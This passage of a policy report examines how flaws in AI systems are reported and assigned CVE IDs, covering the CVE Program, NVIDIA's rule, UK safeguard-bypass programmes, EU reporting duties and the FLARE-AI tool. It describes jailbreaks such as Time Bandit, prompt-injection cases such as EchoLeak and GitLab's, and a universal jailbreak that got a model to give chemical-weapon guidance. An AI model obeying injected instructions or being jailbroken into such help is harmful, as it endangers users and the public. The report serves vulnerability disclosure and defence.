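### What the CVE Program has decided

The CVE Program has not adopted NVIDIA's rule, but its unfinished guidance leans toward a similar approach. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* for 8 January (CVE Program, 2025) record that the program's AI Working Group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should get IDs. The CVE Program (2025) reports that by the end of April there was a first draft of an "AI Playbook" and a proposal to tag AI-related records. Such tags would help people who study the records. Without them, Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities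 within CVEs*, had to build a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into those about attacks on models, those about the AI supply chain, and the rest.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October describe a playbook for companies that release products containing AI, covering prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. The group told the board that most issues arise in applications rather than models, a claim that allows for exceptions, as NVIDIA's post does. The board was still discussing whether to issue the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the programme does not appear to have published it since.

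A flat ban on CVE IDs for models would also conflict with the current CNA rules, which forbid assigners from basing their decision solely on the type of technology. NVIDIA's two questions avoid this conflict because they concern the issue itself.

Most of the CVE Program's work on AI in 2026 concerns flaws that models *find*, usually in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for its 30 July forum on the subject, which produced no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes (CVE Program, 2026). Prompt attacks came up only in a summary of survey comments, as one of several risks of adopting AI.

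By early August the programme had made OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNAs (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms and runs for six months before a formal review. People must validate what the models find. The companies may not assign an ID if the supplier is itself a CNA. They must contact other suppliers first, and can publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. So if an OpenAI model finds a memory error in a small open-source library, OpenAI may be able to assign the ID. The terms don't cover a user who finds a jailbreak in an OpenAI model.

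The August 2026 revision of the CNA rules makes CVE IDs for jailbreaks less likely. Also in 2026, the CVE programme authorised the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, as a CNA with a narrow initial scope. According to TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls*, the alliance's AI arm sees risk moving beyond model behaviour into areas such as identity and authorisation. NVIDIA has a similar view of where the faults lie.

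### Whether the system has room for model flaws

NVIDIA warned that giving CVE IDs to models would add noise. The volume of ordinary reports has since grown so much that limited capacity to handle them is now a separate objection.

The CVE Program had received 18,247 new records in 2026 by mid-April, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). That is about 174 a day, or about 63,500 a year, compared with 48,171 in 2025. In February, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, had forecast 50,000 for 2026, which would require the pace to fall to about 122 a day for the rest of the year. Jerry Gamblin, who tracks CVE data, forecast 70,135, which would require it to rise. The number of CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which assign the IDs, also grew, from 480 in the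 CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) to more than 530 by August 2026. One of them, GitHub, had published over 7,000 IDs in 2026 by then.

Flaws in models would add little to these totals. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) used a narrow definition and counted four AI-specific records in 2024 and thirteen in part of 2025, most of them for prompt injection. Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred a year even if trained models received IDs. Taking that as 500, the share of Gamblin's forecast would be

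500 ÷ 70,135 ≈ 0.7%

Their estimate dates from 2020, and public hubs now hold far more models. But even ten times as many would amount to about 7%.

Staff time per report is a more serious limit. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability response and coordination branch, said in August that her team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at once, clearly more than it had a year earlier. Cybersecurity Dive describes the staff as limited but gives no number, so the load per person is unknown. Twenty jailbreak cases would add about 5% to the caseload and probably more to the work, because an analyst has to repeat each test many times and may have to deal with several vendors. CISA is looking for parts of triage to automate, but jailbreaks are poor candidates, since the analyst must also decide whether the model's answer does any harm.

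The NVD also has less time to analyse records. In April 2026 it decided to analyse only those it prioritises, so a CVE record for a model might never get an independent severity score.

People who run the system disagree about how bad the strain is. Cerkovnik expects the CVE Program to find a way to scale, while Katie Noble, a member of its board, doubts that it can keep up. Neither view settles the dispute over models, because the surge comes from flaws that models find in ordinary software, and those would all still qualify for IDs under NVIDIA's rule. Assigning an ID to an application instead of a model doesn't save analysts any work either, because someone still has to test the same report. A staff shortage is a good reason for a coordinator to take fewer cases with little safety impact, whether they concern models or applications.

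### The rule applied to three cases

The table applies NVIDIA's questions to an infrastructure bug, a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

| | SGLang's template flaw | Time Bandit | GitLab's private issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model fail at its function and break security? | No, the weights played no part | NVIDIA would answer no; the answer could be yes if refusing is part of the function | NVIDIA would probably answer no; the answer could be yes if ignoring injected text is part of the function |
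| Is the issue specific to one model? | No | Unclear, since CERT/CC tested only ChatGPT | Unclear, since the record names no model |
| Where the rule puts the ID | SGLang | ChatGPT, if anywhere | GitLab |
| What happened | CVE-2026-5760, for SGLang | No ID | CVE-2024-3303, for GitLab |

The rule works well for SGLang, where it gives the same result as CERT/CC's decision and directs operators to the software that needs the fix.

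Under NVIDIA's rule, Time Bandit would not get an ID for GPT-4o but might get one for ChatGPT, which flagged the forbidden prompt and then answered it anyway. In most jailbreaks, the filter fails to detect the prompt at all. NVIDIA holds that the application is responsible for detecting hostile prompts, but under the CNA rules a miss by an imperfect detector is usually not a vulnerability. Following both therefore usually means that neither the model nor the application gets an ID. NVIDIA says an ID should go to the application "if appropriate", which does not resolve this. The rule also does not address jailbreaks of downloadable weights, which may have no application around them.

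NVIDIA's post does not discuss prompt injection by name, but its reasoning about applications supports GitLab's decision to assign an ID. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page, CISA rated the technical impact of the flaw as "total", although it judged that attackers could not automate the exploit. Because the impact was so severe, GitLab's customers needed an ID so they would know to upgrade.

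The rule is least helpful when a model gets worse. Suppose a developer updates a model, and injected instructions that used to succeed 3% of the time now succeed 30% of the time. Every application built on the model becomes riskier, though its own code has not changed. The problem is specific to one version, and users could fix it by returning to the previous one, so the answer to NVIDIA's second question is yes. The answer to the first again depends on whether ignoring injected instructions is part of the model's function. If it is not, the rule would leave application makers to work around a fault that one company introduced and could remove.

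## UK guidance, EU law and FLARE-AI: separate or shared reporting channels

NVIDIA's proposal covers which product should carry a CVE ID, but someone who finds a jailbreak must first decide where to report it. The finders of Time Bandit and Inception reported theirs to CERT/CC. Three other approaches have appeared since then, and they differ in how far they separate flaws in model behaviour from ordinary bugs. Two UK agencies proposed that developers run special programmes for people who bypass a model's safeguards. Under EU law, reports of exploited product flaws go to one set of authorities, and reports of serious harm from the most capable models go to another. FLARE-AI, a reporting tool launched in 2026, accepts every kind of flaw on a single form.

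### What AI vendors accept

Most finders contact the vendor first, but many vendors have no channel for reporting flaws. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and found that 96 (36%) had no such channel. Another 40% ran bug bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports, and 16% had programmes that accept reports without paying. The rest offered little more than an email address.

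The researchers compare the 64% of AI vendors that have some reporting channel with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies that run a bounty programme. AI vendors are further behind than this comparison suggests, because only 40% of them run a bounty programme.

Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Model providers did best. About half mentioned AI, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

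A vendor that mentions AI may still turn a report away. Piao and colleagues calculated how often policies treated each kind of flaw as in scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope |
|---|---|
| Flaws described in traditional security terms | 90% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

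Vendors are more likely to accept a flaw the more it resembles a security intrusion. Even if all 48 companies had taken a position on jailbreaks, 27% would be only 13 companies, about 5% of the sample.

Piao and colleagues also linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to the vendors that mentioned AI. Most incidents involved the content of a model's answers, whereas vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical attacks. Journalists and users supply many of the entries and can notice an offensive answer much more easily than stolen weights, so this difference doesn't show that vendors have the wrong priorities. But it does mean people will often want to report the kind of flaw that vendors are least likely to accept.

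### The UK proposal: programmes for safeguard bypasses

In September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*, by Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggested how developers could accept reports of safeguard bypasses. A safeguard here means any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Parsons (2026) quotes the article's examples (*Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, a post for the bug bounty company Intigriti), which include training a model to refuse requests and adding a separate classifier to screen its input or output. Attackers can bypass safeguards through jailbreaks, agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection, so the proposal also covers attacks like EchoLeak, where someone other than the user wrote the hostile text.

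The agencies describe Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. According to Professional Security, the agencies started from the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit, its guidance for organisations that receive reports about software. They also drew on AISI's work judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in which people attacked AI agents.

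Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the principles. Each has a counterpart in software disclosure, but developers have to do different things for safeguards.

| Principle | Counterpart for software | What changes for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what success is | A list of products and accepted types of flaw | The developer must decide which answers are harmful enough to count |
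| Review the system internally and deal with known weaknesses before launch | Testing a product before inviting outsiders | The developer can reduce known weaknesses but may be unable to remove them |
| Make reports easy to track and reproduce, with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing | A case number and steps to repeat the attack | A conversation ID can show what the model answered, even if the same prompt fails later |
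| Have sound basic security first | Staff and procedures that can handle a report | The developer will hold a collection of working bypasses that others would like to steal |

The advice about IDs is the most useful addition because jailbreaks can be hard to replicate. With a conversation ID, a developer can look up the exchange in its own records and see which model version produced it. This confirms that the bypass happened once, but only repeated attempts can show how often it works. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can't see those records, so it would need the developer's cooperation to use the ID.

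Kate S and Kirk warn that triage could take a lot of staff time and that having a programme doesn't make a model safe. Among other questions, they leave open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used, how public a programme should be, and how companies should handle an attack that works on several models. For software, CVSS, the embargo and the neutral coordinator roughly answer these three questions. CERT/CC had struggled with at least two of them, severity and multiple vendors, in its jailbreak notes a few months earlier.

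A proposal in which each developer runs its own programme is weakest on flaws that affect several models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, are coordination problems and not bugs in one vendor's product. It advises programmes to decide how to take in AI findings before the number of reports forces them to.

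### Why jailbreak finders object to the vendors' terms

When the UK agencies wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had just started bounty programmes for safeguard bypasses, and the agencies thought these could be useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that such programmes still left finders without a safe way to report. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.

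According to their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who finds that the same jailbreak works on another company's model may not be free to tell that company. The developers also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that outsiders can't see.

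Researchers outside these programmes have fewer options. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, which have no space for explaining a method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply.

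One unanswered email doesn't establish how a company treats reports, and both men would benefit from better terms. The programme rules are stronger evidence because anyone can compare them. Anthropic has also shown that more open terms are possible. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model over its cyber capabilities, the company opened a channel for jailbreaks that elicit help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report without an NDA, tell other affected vendors, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only that kind of jailbreak.

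Google has defended its position by arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, because a filter is quick to add but leaves the model itself unchanged. If a developer can quickly add a filter, that is reason enough to accept the report.

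Under the proposal, NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could always notify governments and other affected developers. The proposal also calls for developers to publish their grading criteria and keep their programmes open all year.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would vet people who submit jailbreaks, grade the reports against one standard with help from outside specialists, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies under a limited embargo, and then help the finder publish. Participating developers would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the fixes took.

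The software embargo is harder to apply to model flaws than this makes it seem. Embargoes work for software because a fix usually ends most of the danger. A jailbreak that several hosted services have blocked may still work on a model whose weights anyone can download, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. The proposed limits on publishing prompts help, but a clearinghouse would sometimes have to keep a method secret long after every participating company had dealt with it.

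### Two duties in EU law

The UK proposal and the clearinghouse are voluntary. EU law requires companies to report in two situations, and discovering a flaw is not enough to trigger the requirement in either.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, including in products already on the market. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

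The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
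| What triggers a report | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
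| Who receives it | The national CSIRT designated as coordinator and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one platform | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadlines | A warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | "Without undue delay" |
| Start date | 11 September 2026 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |

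The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to submit a final report on a severe incident within one month after the 72-hour notification, and to tell affected users about the incident and what they can do. Under the AI Act, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may choose to sign, turns "without undue delay" into days. The first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for the other harms. (A separate duty in Article 73 of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The EU has postponed its main requirements for those systems to December 2027 at the earliest.)

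The two duties would apply to the report's three kinds of case roughly as follows.

| Case | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Probably not | Only if someone uses it and one of the listed harms follows |
| A bug in an inference server | Yes, if attackers exploit it and the software is part of a commercial product | Rarely, and only if a covered model is involved in one of the listed harms |
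| A mixed incident, such as data theft through prompt injection and an unsafe tool | Yes, if attackers exploit it and the application is a covered product | Only if a covered model is involved in one of the listed harms |

The Cyber Resilience Act leaves some doubt about jailbreaks. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, which is as broad as CERT/CC's definition. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot is arguably exploiting it without its owner's permission, since the terms of use forbid jailbreaking. But the Act's explanatory recitals describe active exploitation as a security breach that affects users or other people, and give the example of a weakness in how a product checks identities. A user who gets a chatbot to give a drug recipe has not breached anyone's security in that sense. It is also unclear whether downloadable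 weights are a product under the Act, which defines software as consisting of computer code.

The recitals exclude flaws found during good-faith testing from the reporting duty, so neither the demonstration of LeftoverLocals nor the finders' tests of Time Bandit would have triggered a report. For a jailbreak, the AI Act requires a report only after harm has occurred and the company knows its model was involved. A developer could therefore learn of a universal jailbreak, decline to fix it, and not have to report it to either authority.

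Inference servers raise a different problem, because the people closest to an exploited bug could have no duty to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act. Many of these servers are open source, and the Act mostly leaves out volunteers who give software away, though it places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects. A company that sells a product containing SGLang would have to report an exploited flaw, but SGLang's maintainers might not. An operator such as NEAR AI might not have to either if it sells only a hosted service, since the Act generally leaves those services to other EU law.

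Which company must report a mixed incident also depends on who developed the model. Suppose an attacker had used EchoLeak to steal a company's mail before Microsoft fixed the flaw. Microsoft supplies the assistant, so any duty under the Cyber Resilience Act would fall on Microsoft. If another company developed the model, the AI Act's duty would fall on that developer, which may never hear of the theft. A company with both duties has to report the flaw attackers are using to the CSIRT and the resulting harm to the AI Office, with different deadlines and evidence for each.

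These laws do little for finders so far, because both duties fall on companies. When the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect in December 2027, anyone will be able to report a vulnerability to a CSIRT or ENISA. Whether a CSIRT will then accept a report of a jailbreak depends on the same unclear definition.

### FLARE-AI: one form for every flaw

FLARE-AI grew out of a 2024 workshop on independent AI testing. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented the resulting paper, in which 34 authors called for standard flaw reports and shared infrastructure for passing them on. Another predecessor was the flaw disclosure process proposed by Cattell and colleagues. Their planned trial went ahead at the DEF CON conference in 2024.

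Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the tool in *FLARE-AI*. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, of which three allow anonymous reports and eight share reports with other organisations. The forms vary widely in length and coverage.

| Form | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 |
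| Google's AI programme | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents in any system | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 6 | 17–30 |

They also consulted 49 people at 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including two from CERT/CC, one from CISA and nine from AI developers. Finders wanted a short form, while report recipients wanted a detailed one. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires only a few fields and shows others when earlier answers make them relevant.

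The reporter starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the normal process and refers the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone trying to report it. The other two questions sort reports into four types. The paper does not spell out which answers lead to which type, but the names suggest this:

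| | Someone with bad intent could use it | No malicious use likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident (attacks on exposed Ray clusters) | Real-world incident (a chatbot that reinforced a user's delusions) |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability (SGLang's template flaw, Time Bandit) | Hazard (a model that often invents drug doses) |

An infrastructure bug and a jailbreak can therefore fall into the same category, as SGLang's template flaw and Time Bandit do here. The category depends on what has happened and who might exploit the flaw, so nobody has to decide which layer of the system is at fault. The form has a section on the factors responsible, though, which corresponds to CWE's weakness types. Academic reviewers doubted that reporters could fill it in, since an outsider usually can't tell whether training data or a system prompt caused a response. Leaving the question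 to the recipient is sensible, but a coordinator who wants to know the layer still has to work it out.

In the remaining steps, the reporter identifies the system, describes the flaw and its impact, and can add evidence, steps to reproduce it and statistics on how often those steps work. Such statistics would have improved CERT/CC's jailbreak notes, neither of which gave a success rate. The reporter can then choose recipients or download the report as a structured file without sending it to anyone.

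The paper's sample report shows that these files need checking. It describes how researchers extracted part of the weights of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system. It also records that harm has already occurred, though the flaw was found in testing. OpenAI would still receive the report, but a CVE record built automatically from it would name a model that the description does not mention.

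### From FLARE-AI to VINCE

FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, and the reporter makes the final choice. If the reporter tags a model, FLARE-AI adds the model's developer to the list. It suggests coordinators such as CERT/CC for security flaws and incident databases for harm that has already occurred.

CERT/CC receives the reports in VINCE. Greg Strom, a software engineer at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), built that connection, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Staff from CERT/CC and from the SEI's AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which the SEI founded in 2023, review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the companies affected. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, points out that a finder usually spots a problem in one model and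 does not check whether other vendors share it. Automatic routing can't identify those vendors, because it relies on the systems the finder has tagged, but analysts could do so by trying the attack on other products.

McIlvenny also helped write CERT/CC's 2024 report, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Longpre and colleagues cite it as evidence that coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws within their existing procedures, but that reporting remains fragmented. Their own paper shows how far apart the two fields still are. They write that the CVE system has recorded only two IDs related to machine learning. In fact, more than two CVE records are labelled as prompt injection.

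McIlvenny expects CERT/CC to issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes for flaws reported this way. That should work for infrastructure bugs, but it is doubtful for jailbreaks, since CERT/CC assigned no IDs to the jailbreaks it published in 2025 and the CVE rules have since become less favourable.

CERT/CC's published triage model depends heavily on whether the supplier has answered the finder, so it also works poorly with a form that notifies everyone at once. If a FLARE-AI report reaches a developer and CERT/CC at the same time, the developer has had no chance to answer. An analyst who assumes the developer will respond would decline or track nearly every such report, including a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, unless the exploit was "super effective". An analyst who treats the developer as silent would coordinate nearly all of them. Waiting a week or two before triage would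 solve this, as long as CERT/CC tells the finder that it is waiting.

FLARE-AI reports may also lack other information needed for triage. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the flaw is already public, which is the first question in CERT/CC's triage. FLARE-AI includes it as an optional field. Coordinators also asked for a field recording whether the finder had told other companies or agencies, but the paper's list of optional fields doesn't include one. Contact details are optional as well, and analysts can't follow up with anonymous finders.

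### Evidence of use

FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it as a demonstration on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other recipients, it gave the reporter a list of targets and a file to send. Neither the launch post nor Carnegie Mellon's announcement gives the number of reports received or describes a flaw that a vendor fixed because of a report.

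The best evidence so far comes from the consultations, in which security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They pointed out confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the developers corrected. These sessions show that experienced people can complete the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research the more important questions of whether the form leads to more reports and faster triage.

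FLARE-AI's success also depends on companies that have no obligation to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a concrete first step towards their clearinghouse but note that it relies on developers choosing to engage. They suggest that some may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone sue them for negligence. The EU duties could strengthen that reluctance, because a company has a reason not to look closely if its deadline starts when it becomes aware of a problem. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, however, ignoring evidence of an attack is itself risky. FLARE-AI does not directly help companies meet these duties, since it does not format reports for the AI Office or other regulators.

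The other worry is the volume of reports. Security researchers warned that many could differ only in the wording of a prompt, and recommended software that groups reports by meaning. Specialists quoted in *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, an article in Argentina's El Destape, also expect difficulty in filtering out irrelevant reports and in winning the support of bodies with enough authority to validate the rest. FLARE-AI by default keeps no central store of reports, so if fifty people report the same jailbreak, only a recipient who gets all fifty reports will know. This makes it misleading to compare FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a website that shows service outages from users' complaints, as its creators do according to the same article.

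CERT/CC would receive FLARE-AI reports while its other work grows. Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover, also discloses them through VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The two sources bring different work, because Gold Eagle is meant to validate flaws and remove duplicates before disclosure, whereas a FLARE-AI report may come from someone who has never reported a flaw before.

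### A mixed report in each channel

Suppose a researcher finds that a web page can make an assistant fetch files from a company's internal network. The model follows instructions on the page, and a tool in the application fails to check addresses, as in CrewAI. One company trained the model and another built the application.

Under the UK approach, a researcher would report the injection to the model developer's programme for safeguard bypasses and the missing check to the application vendor's ordinary programme, if it has one. Each company would get a report that its staff know how to handle. But if the model developer copied the NDAs that OpenAI and Anthropic use for weapons-related jailbreaks, a researcher who reported there first might not be allowed to tell the application vendor about the missing check, which is the easier flaw to fix.

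In the EU, neither company would have to report anything until an attacker used the flaw. The application vendor might then have 24 hours to warn a CSIRT, and its warning would naturally focus on the tool.

With FLARE-AI, the researcher could tag both products and send the same report to both companies and to CERT/CC. All three would see the whole attack, but each company could treat it as mainly the other's problem. CERT/CC could prevent that by splitting the report by attack step, as it partly did for CrewAI. This would require the researcher to have described each step separately, and a report with only the six required fields may have a single description of the whole attack.
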